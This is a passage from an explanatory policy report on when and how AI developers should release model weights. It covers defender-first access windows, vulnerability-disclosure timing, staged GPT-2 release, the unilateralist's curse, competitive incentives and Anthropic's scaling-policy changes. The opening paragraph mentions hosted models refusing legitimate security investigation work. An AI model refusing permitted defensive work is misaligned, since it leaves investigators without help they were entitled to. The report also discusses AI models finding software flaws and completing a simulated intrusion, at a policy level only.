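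But this is one case, and Hugging Face has more hardware and expertise than most victims of hacking. Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, or how long a provider would take to make an exception. Nobody ran the same analysis on several models, either, to see how much GLM-5.2 contributed. The case shows that an open model already in circulation was useful, but not that developers should publish more powerful ones. Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Both Hugging Face and Commey recommend that defenders keep a model ready to run themselves. Commey adds that providers could offer identified investigators an emergency mode, with isolated workspaces and records that nobody can secretly alter. If that worked, defenders would have less need for published weights.

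### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Some of Commey's questions come from an earlier debate about publishing research papers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether publishing AI research increases or reduces misuse. They ask whether attackers and defenders could each use the knowledge, and whether they would have got it anyway, which Commey expresses as a substitution rate.

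When OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that developers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. They expect publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have the skill to use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. They are of little use to a state with its own leading laboratory, or to someone who can neither run the model nor pay a host to run it.

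This suggests that Commey's three groups are too broad for a real decision. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could estimate a substitution rate for each profile it worries about. For example, a criminal gang with money but no biologist might quickly find a substitute for a hacking model but take years to find one for a biology model.

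Commey's substitution rate includes the chance that another developer will publish a similar model. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that chance out and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey's approach is better for predicting what one release will change, because a rival's model can cause harm whether or not publishing it was wise. Shevlane and Dafoe's is better for writing a rule, because otherwise every developer could cite the others' expected releases as a reason to publish. Leaving rivals out does not automatically favour withholding, because it lowers the substitution rate for defenders as well as adversaries. The case for control is stronger if adversaries would take longer to find a substitute, but weaker if defenders would.

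Their other main question is whether knowing about an attack helps anyone stop it. With software flaws it usually does, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system. Knowing how a uranium centrifuge is designed does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter either.

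Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be of the second kind, because it exploits the ways people deal with one another. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software can detect some fakes, but attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not consider the other benefits of publication, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

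A developer using Commey's method has reason to do a separate calculation for each kind of misuse. His simplified version includes the ratio of the harm a unit of capability does in adversaries' hands to the harm it prevents in defenders' hands. That ratio should be lower for hacking than for voice fraud or biological weapons, because defenders can repair software. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a patch protects only those who have installed it.

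## When does giving defenders the model first reduce harm?

Defenders usually need more time than attackers, because they have to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. A developer can try to offset this with a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. The window delays the public's benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the defenders get enough done before it ends.

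### GPT-2's release in four stages

GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so OpenAI released the model's four sizes one at a time during 2019.

| Month | Size published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A research paper |
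| May | 355 million weights | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million weights | A first report on the model's effects |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI wanted time to study the risks and benefits of each model size before publishing the next. It also wanted researchers to prepare defences and the public to become more sceptical of what they read. Meanwhile, four research groups had early access to the larger sizes and studied misuse, detection, bias and how readers reacted.

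Some of what researchers learned from earlier versions of GPT-2 was directly relevant to the next release. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers judged hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75 per cent, close to that for real New York Times articles. A follow-up study found a smaller difference in credibility between the two largest versions than between the two middle ones, which made the final release easier to justify.

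OpenAI also watched public forums, where it saw some people discussing misuse but few concrete plans and no clear attempts. Those people showed little technical skill, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had attracted them. It acknowledged that it could not observe governments or skilled criminals this way. The lack of visible misuse may mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and the report has no comparison that could distinguish between the two explanations.

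Testing detection only on a small model can make a developer too confident about detecting text from a larger one. A simple program could distinguish the smallest model's text from human writing 88 per cent of the time, but the largest model's only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI later built a better detector that was right about 95 per cent of the time.

Even a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine-written posts is less useful than it sounds. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, it would flag 95 of them along with 495 human posts, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. A platform could still use a detector that misses most machine-written text, provided it almost never flags human writing. Partners at the Middlebury Institute, who studied extremist uses of GPT-2, found that an existing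 detector behaved roughly like this. If it flagged even 1 or 2 per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, the platform would have good reason to investigate.

Critics made two arguments against the delay. The Brown University students who published their own version wanted to show that withholding the model was futile. OpenAI partly agreed, writing in its report that secrecy would not work once it had described the model and published smaller versions. The researchers who had built GROVER, a similar model, argued that developers should release text generators because these models are the best detectors of their own output. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse, and that their best detector used a different kind of model, which could not generate text like GPT-2's.

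The samples OpenAI published in May strengthen that reply, because they let anyone train a detector on the largest model's writing six months before OpenAI released the model. Defenders sometimes need only a model's output, which a developer can share without committing to a date for public release.

### How long to keep a software flaw secret

People who find flaws in software have faced a similar problem for decades. If they publish a flaw at once, attackers can use it before the software's maker has repaired it, but if they tell only the maker, it may delay the repair. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a maker who decides when to release a patch. In this model, the best policy is to keep the flaw secret for a limited time, which lets the maker write a patch but pressures it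 to do so quickly.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a maker can fix a flaw in 6 weeks if it hurries, but takes 40 weeks if nobody sets a deadline. If the deadline is more than 6 weeks away, it finishes just before the deadline. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it cause 1 unit of loss a week. Once the flaw is public, the loss rises to 10 units a week until the patch is ready.

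| Policy (invented example) | Loss while secret | Loss after publication | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Publish after 3 weeks | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Publish after 6 weeks | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Publish after 12 weeks | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Never publish | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The software industry's usual deadline for disclosing a flaw is 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for such deadlines to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must fix it before anyone else rediscovers it, and attackers must need a fairly long time to turn a published patch into an attack. AI weakens all three, because many people can now easily find the same flaw, and the time from patch to attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

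An earlier paper, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, models a game between software makers, their customers and a hacker. It finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. A hacker who finds flaws easily will attack whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy protects little. Landolt and colleagues start from this result and argue that if AI makes searching easy for everyone, defenders' main remaining advantage is having a better model than the attackers.

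### A race between defender and attacker

Landolt and colleagues turn this idea into a game played by a developer, a defender and an attacker. It lasts 48 weeks and involves up to three software flaws.

1. The developer chooses a window of 0 to 48 weeks. During the window the defender has the new model and the attacker has the previous one. The developer can also withhold the new model from both for the whole game.
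2. Each week the defender attempts one step on one flaw: finding it, writing a patch, testing the patch or releasing it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it.
3. Each week the attacker also attempts one step: finding a flaw, preparing an attack or carrying one out. Once a patch is public, the attacker can work backwards from it instead of finding the flaw independently.
4. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the player's model. A successful attack costs the defender 1 unit a week if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more users install it.
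5. The developer adds up the damage, the cost of the defender's work and the cost of delaying public release, and chooses the window with the best total.

The game is solved from the last week backwards, so each player's choice in any week accounts for the best play in later weeks. Unlike real defenders, the defender in the game can always see how far the attacker has got. The attacker cares only about causing damage, not about the cost of attacking, so the losses are larger than they would be against a real criminal.

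If attackers and defenders always have the same model, better models don't help the defender much. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete. Better models speed up both sides, but users still take nine weeks to install a patch, so an attacker who is ready sooner has more time to do damage.

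Their estimates of weekly success rates suggest a further cause. The average time a step takes is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

| Model used | Attacker has a working attack | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

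With GPT-4o, the defender releases a patch before the attacker is ready on average, despite having more steps to complete. With newer models, the attacker finishes first. The estimated chance of preparing an attack in a given week rises more than sixfold, from 4 to 26 per cent, while the chance of writing a patch rises less than fourfold, from 9 to 31 per cent. The result therefore depends on newer models helping attackers more, as well as on the number of steps. A new model that mainly improved patching and testing could help defenders even if everyone got it at once.

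Giving defenders the model first can put them ahead of attackers. A defender with Mythos Preview releases a patch after 10 weeks on average, but an attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs 12. If the attacker stays a generation behind, the defender's welfare improves from −13.22 to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. Withholding the new model from both sides doesn't produce a comparable improvement, because it gives the defender no advantage over the attacker.

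To test how much their results depend on the estimates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of success rates for each change of model and solved a one-flaw version of the game with each set.

| New model (and the one it replaces) | Draws in which a window was best | Median best window | Average fall in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
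| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

In the main case study, the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best window for giving defenders the model first is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues obtained the success rates behind all these results by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from published test results. The random draws reflect only how much these simulated experts disagreed. Because one model produced all five experts' estimates, they may share mistakes that the range of 80 to 95 per cent does not account for.

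Nobody measured the loss from delay either. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and, for the case study, used 0.05 units a week, which lies within the range where a limited window is best. At that rate, a 24-week window loses 1.2 units to delay and gains 3.48. If each week of delay lost more than about 0.145 units, the same window would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The best window also lengthens with the number of flaws, from 12 weeks with one to 24 with two. A real defender may have hundreds to repair, so the game is much stronger evidence for giving defenders some head start than for making it 24 weeks.

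### The chance of finishing in time

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker can't get an equivalent of the new model until the window closes. Commey drops this assumption and counts a window as successful only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. Let m be the yearly rate at which defenders deploy, T the length of the window in years, and L, as before, the rate at which attackers find a substitute.

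Defenders deploy at about time t with a probability density of me^(−mt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−Lt). Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives:

Chance of success = ∫ m e^(−mt) e^(−Lt) dt, from 0 to T

= m/(m + L) × (1 − e^(−(m + L)T))

The fraction m/(m + L) is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the window never closes. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Commey's illustrative baseline has m = 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average, and L = 0.95. His case with slow defenders and fast attackers has m = 0.5 and L = 4. The middle column below doubles the speed of deployment in his baseline.

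| Length of window | m = 2.5, L = 0.95 | m = 5, L = 0.95 | m = 0.5, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 65% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 84% | 11% |
| No end date | 72% | 84% | 11% |

In the baseline, doubling a six-month window raises the chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, while doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 80 per cent. Money for testing and installing patches may therefore help more than extra months of secrecy. With slow defenders and fast attackers, the chance of success is only one in nine, even if the window never ends.

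The formula can also test Landolt and colleagues' assumption that attackers remain behind for all 24 weeks. At Commey's baseline rate, the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is about 65 per cent. If a comparable open model takes six months to appear on average, so that L is 2, the chance is about 40 per cent. A head start that ends early can still be useful, because patches released before it ends have already begun to spread. But the expected gain would be smaller than 3.48, which requires the full 24 weeks.

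Whether such a chance justifies a window depends on what the preparation achieves. In the running invented example, with its 10 per cent chance of danger, suppose that a window costs 2 of the 20 from a safe model and that prepared defenders would halve the loss of 100 from a dangerous one. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the release is worth:

0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100) = 9.2

Publishing at once is worth 8, so the window is better. With an 11 per cent chance of success, the window would be worth only about 6.8, even if a longer delay had no added downside. The two options are worth the same when the chance is 36 per cent. This calculation assumes that the developer publishes at the end whatever happens. The window would be worth more if the developer might learn that the model is dangerous and decide not to publish it.

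Commey's full calculation, which counts other drawbacks and benefits, favours a longer window of 1.72 years in his baseline. This window raises the chance of deploying in time by only about 12 percentage points compared with a six-month window, so much of its advantage probably comes from postponing casual misuse and the permanent loss from publication. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

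### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a defender-first approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model was available to the public. That was roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6.

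The 271 repairs are better evidence than a count of flaws found, because in Commey's terms a window succeeds only when protection is in place. It is harder to tell how much harm the repairs prevented, since some of the flaws might never have interested an attacker, and a browser with many flaws may still have others. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software much better. AI may make such repairs more valuable than they were then, because attackers who later get a similar model will probably find many of the same flaws.

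Mozilla may also be an unusually good case, because it controls its own software and can send patches to its users. A company that runs old industrial equipment may have to wait for a supplier to write the patch and then for a safe time to shut the equipment down. Its m would be far lower, so the same early access would protect it much less.

The partners' lead over everyone else shrank within months. GLM-5.3's result on Anthropic's Chrome test suggests that attackers could have had a substitute for Mythos Preview within about five months of the project's start, sooner than the 168 days in Landolt and colleagues' case study. GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos Preview on hacking in general, so how much of a head start a partner still had in autumn 2026 depended on the kind of flaw it was repairing.

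### Who should get the model first?

Giving the model to more defenders protects more systems but also gives attackers more places to steal it from, a trade-off Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019. Commey's formula leaves out leaks from recipients, but they are easy to add because a leak is another way for attackers to get the model. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model in a year, each one adds about 0.01 to L. The table uses a six-month window and Commey's baseline rates, but the shares of systems covered are invented.

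| Recipients (invented example) | Chance of finishing in time | Share of systems covered | Expected share protected in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 15% |
| 50 | 55% | 50% | 27% |
| 200 | 43% | 75% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 95% | 18% |

With these figures, 200 recipients is the best of the four choices. The right number would be higher if the developer kept the weights on its own servers, because it could then close a stolen account before the thief had used it much. But hosting doesn't protect what the recipients discover. A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker even without access to the model, so a developer should check how recipients store their findings as well as how they log in.

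The choice of recipients matters as much as the number. The makers of browsers, operating systems and widely used free software can protect millions of people who never see the model. Large technology companies are attractive partners because they are likely to deploy repairs quickly, but they may need the least help. Patches to other people's software don't help a small organisation fix the software it writes itself.

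Contract terms can further narrow which defenders get the model. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-2 banned commercial use and required partners to report every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. But the agreement limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited. A university with lawyers might negotiate that term, but a volunteer programmer probably could not. Solaiman and colleagues found such negotiations slow and suggested vetting partners once for access to several models, as some genetics databases do.

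They also warned that private sharing should not put researchers with little computing power at too great a disadvantage, and that developers should avoid conflicts of interest. Those concerns are more serious when the recipients are businesses. Early access to a model that finds software flaws may also help a business write better software than its competitors, and the developer has a commercial reason to favour its best customers. An outside body could set the criteria for choosing recipients or review the list, but each extra step would use up some of the defenders' head start.

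Defenders who get no early access may end up worse off than the average figures suggest. Landolt and colleagues' game has a single defender who represents everyone, so nobody can be excluded. Commey allows for partial coverage, and in his baseline the selected group has about half the defensive reach of public access. When early access ends, the excluded defenders get the new model on the same day as attackers, with no time to prepare. If the selected group has fixed the most popular software by then, attackers may turn to programs that nobody has checked.

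Sharing the findings instead of the model can help these defenders. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, decides which are most urgent and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. These warnings can reach an organisation that no developer would have chosen as a partner, but someone there still has to install the patch.

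## How do other developers' choices change the decision?

A defender-first window ends early if another company publishes a similar model. Keeping a model private achieves little unless every rival with a comparable model does the same. A developer therefore has to consider what its rivals will do and how they might respond to its decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each wants to publish only if that would benefit society. Each makes its own estimate of the benefits and harms. If one publishes, the capability is available to everyone, whatever the other four think.

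Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group whose members can each act alone will act too often, even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. One of their examples is the landowner Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought it harmless, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

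In their mathematical model, each developer's estimate is the true value of release plus a random error. Suppose that the true value is −1 and that the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes by mistake if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The chance that at least one of five independent developers makes this mistake is:

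1 − 0.841^5 = 0.58

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one publishes by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The average of the five estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the developer with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The release problem is milder for steps that developers can undo, such as opening hosted access.

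### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for developers to share their evidence. If the five averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of publishing by mistake would fall to about 1 per cent. But people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and some evidence about dangerous abilities is unsafe to share.

Developers can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. Each asks what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and publishes only if the answer is still positive. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a developer should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54 when two developers could publish, and above 1 when four could. With four developers, the threshold of 1 lowers the chance that any of them publishes a model worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent. For a model worth +1, the chance falls only from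 nearly 100 to 94 per cent.

A third remedy is to let the group decide. If five developers vote and accept the result, the chance of a mistaken release is about 3 per cent. A developer that can't arrange a vote can instead release its model only if it thinks most of the others would agree. It is less clear who should vote. A poll of companies with powerful models leaves out companies that never built one because they thought it too dangerous, and everyone else a release would affect.

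Developers could also defer to the law, but national laws may only move the problem to governments, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. Scientists have sometimes coordinated without a law. In 1974 American microbiologists decided together to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

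The 58 per cent figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent, which is unlikely because they use similar tests and read the same research. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance of a mistaken release by at least one of the five falls to about 41 per cent. If their errors are identical, it is 16 per cent, the same as for a single developer. Shared errors also make the remedies less effective, because if every developer's tests miss the same danger, all five will vote for release.

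Deferring to others can also block good releases. If five bodies must all approve a release worth +1, and each makes errors of the same size as before, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly refuses. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to them presumably opposed the leak, so a vote among those colleagues would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They concede that deference could do harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone.

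Deferring to other developers is easier to defend for model weights than for many other initiatives, because a developer that wrongly withholds weights can usually release them later. But the argument for deference assumes that developers share the same goals, and companies also want to beat each other.

### A race in which openness helps rivals

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model that competition as a game. Each developer wants its scientific progress to be as far ahead of its strongest rival's as possible, or as little behind. A developer that opens its model gains from outsiders' improvements and from a better reputation, which helps it recruit. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it. Opening is worthwhile if it adds more to the developer's progress than to its strongest rival's.

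In an invented example, a leader stands at 10 and a follower at 6, and either would gain 1 by opening its model. The leader would also gain 0.2 by learning from the follower's model if it were open, and the follower would gain 3 by learning from the leader's. If the follower opens, it moves to 7 and the leader to 10.2, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2. If the leader opens instead, it moves to 11 and the follower to 9, so the gap shrinks to 2, which the leader doesn't want. The follower should therefore open its model, and the leader should keep its own closed.

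The real market partly fits this prediction. Moonshot and Z.ai published models that were months behind the best closed ones, and OpenAI published gpt-oss while keeping its strongest models closed. The game also suggests a commercial reason for Alibaba to withhold the weights of its latest Qwen models, since the leaders can learn more from a company that has caught up. These examples are not strong evidence for the game, because companies may also publish to win customers or in response to government policy.

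A developer with several rivals may do best by opening its model partly. Suppose the developer would gain 1 from opening its model fully. Rival A stands at 10 and would gain 0.5, while rival B stands at 9 and would gain 3. If the developer opens its model by a fraction a, each of the three gets that fraction of its full gain.

| Degree of openness, a (invented example) | Developer's gain | Rival A's position | Rival B's position | Change relative to the strongest rival |
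|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 10.8 | -0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 12 | -1 |

At first A is the strongest rival, and each step towards openness helps the developer twice as much as it helps A. B gains faster than A but is still behind it. B catches A when 10 + 0.5a = 9 + 3a, which gives a = 0.4. Beyond that point B is the strongest rival and gains three times as much from each step as the developer does, so the developer should stop there. If it had to choose between fully open and fully closed, it would stay closed and lose the 0.2 benefit of partial openness.

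With only two players, the strongest rival is always the same one. Each step towards openness changes the gap by the same amount, so if the first step is worthwhile, the last one is too. The developer should open fully against A alone and stay closed against B alone. If a step helped both players equally, every degree of openness would be equally good.

A developer can't easily choose an openness of 0.4. It might publish weights without the training data, or an older model without the newest one, but rivals may learn most of what they need from a small part of a release. Mladenovic and colleagues warn that their results are highly sensitive to the gains assumed for every player. Their safer rule for the all-or-nothing choice is to open the model if no rival would gain as much as the developer, and to keep it closed if every rival would gain more.

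The game leaves out misuse. It measures social benefit by total scientific progress, which is always highest when everyone publishes everything, provided that publishing sets nobody back. The game can help predict which companies will publish, but it can't show whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

### Private and social incentives

In Commey's account, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, which can lead it to publish either more or less than a social planner would. A company that sells hosted access would lose revenue and control over its product by publishing the weights, while one that sells related products, such as computing services, might gain customers.

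The table adds two such companies to the running example. Their figures, which are also invented, show how publishing would change each company's own position.

| Decision-maker (invented example) | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Publishes if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner | +20 | -100 | 17% |
| Company selling hosted access | -3 | -5 | Never publishes |
| Company selling related products | +6 | -2 | 75% |

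The first company would withhold even a model it knew to be safe, and society would forgo a benefit of 20. The second would release a model that had a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous. Its own expected gain would be 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, but the expected value to society would be 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28.

The second company gets 30 per cent of the benefit of a safe release. If the law also made it bear 30 per cent of the harm, its loss from a dangerous release would be 30, and it would stop publishing when the probability of danger reached 6/36, or 17 per cent, as the planner would. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the model and the company has enough money to pay. Liability would not make the first company publish a safe model, so a government that wanted it to publish would have to pay for the release or make it profitable in some other way.

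These incentives can also bias each company's estimate of the danger. Such biases don't cancel out as random errors do, especially if most of the developers voting on a release have the same business model.

### "Others will release anyway"

A developer may accept that its model is dangerous but argue that withholding it is pointless because someone else will publish an equivalent. The argument is sound if the other model would be as useful to the same attackers, would appear at about the same time, and would appear whatever this developer did. The earlier discussion of substitutes covers the first two conditions, so we assume here that they hold.

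If someone else is likely to publish an equivalent model anyway, a harmful release becomes a smaller mistake but is still a mistake, because its expected benefit and expected harm shrink by the same proportion. In the running example with a 30 per cent chance of danger, publishing has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. If there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will publish an equivalent model, this developer's release makes a difference only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, so its expected value is −1.6.

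The developer needs another reason to publish. Suppose its version would bring society an extra benefit of 2 because its safeguards are better than the rival's. Publishing is then worthwhile if the chance of a rival release is above 87.5 per cent. Winning customers from the rival benefits the company, but not necessarily society.

The third condition, that the other release would happen regardless, is often the hardest to establish. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the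 German threat. He had correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but their ability to make the same discovery did not show that Germany was close to a weapon.

Developers may also publish because they expect others to. In another invented example, two developers have equally dangerous models. If either publishes, each loses 10 from the harm. A developer that publishes also gains 4 in customers and reputation.

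| Invented example | The other holds back | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| This developer holds back | 0 | -10 |
| This developer publishes | -6 | -6 |

Each developer prefers to make the same choice as the other. Publishing always has a payoff of −6, while holding back has an expected payoff of −10 multiplied by the chance that the other publishes. A developer should therefore publish if it thinks that chance is above 60 per cent. If both put it at 70 per cent, both publish and both seem to have been right. Yet each would have been better off by 6 if both had put it at 50 per cent, because neither would have published.

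The fear that a rival will publish is more reasonable when there are more rivals. If each of ten rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, which is enough to make this developer publish too.

Public commitments, outside inspections or a shared rule could help developers in this position by making each think the other is less likely to publish. These measures would be less effective if publishing brought a private gain of 12 instead of 4, because each developer would then publish even if it were sure the other would hold back. Both would need a penalty as well as reassurance. Rivals do respond to rules, as when Tencent removed cyber functions from a model after China's commerce ministry drafted an export ban, described earlier. Anyone who argues that others will release anyway should therefore say which rules they assume those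 others will face.

### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment did not mention rivals, but Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced it with commitments that depend partly on competitors. The new commitments apply to training and hosted access as well as to publishing weights, but they rest on the same reasoning about rivals.

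Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, took effect on July 8. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive price or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

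| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |

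Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. The pressure to go ahead is also greatest in these situations. Anthropic can still pause when the commitments don't apply, and its policy says it would strongly consider doing so. If competitors' risks play a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must approve the risk report.

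Another argument for the change, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, a contributor to the change says that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The contributor concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter on the post replied that if the policy was conditional, Anthropic could have said so from the start, and called the change massive.

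The commenter has the stronger argument, because a right to revise a promise is different from a condition written into it. It is harder to judge whether the new policy is worse. In the two-developer example, both models would stay private if each developer promised to hold back as long as the other did, and each could check on the other. Anthropic's promise is weaker because it requires clear or strong evidence about rivals, which secretive companies rarely provide.

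In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, which its chief executive called proactive and significant given the competition, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company can hold back somewhat without waiting for its rivals. But a six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead, and we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do if a longer pause meant losing the lead.

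Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues that a leading company can raise its rivals' safety standards by example, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to race. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Someone who opposes a pause only because others would continue should say yes. Answering no implies a belief that the benefits of going ahead outweigh the risks, which should be defended without relying on what rivals might do.

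## How can a release policy be built to change with the evidence?

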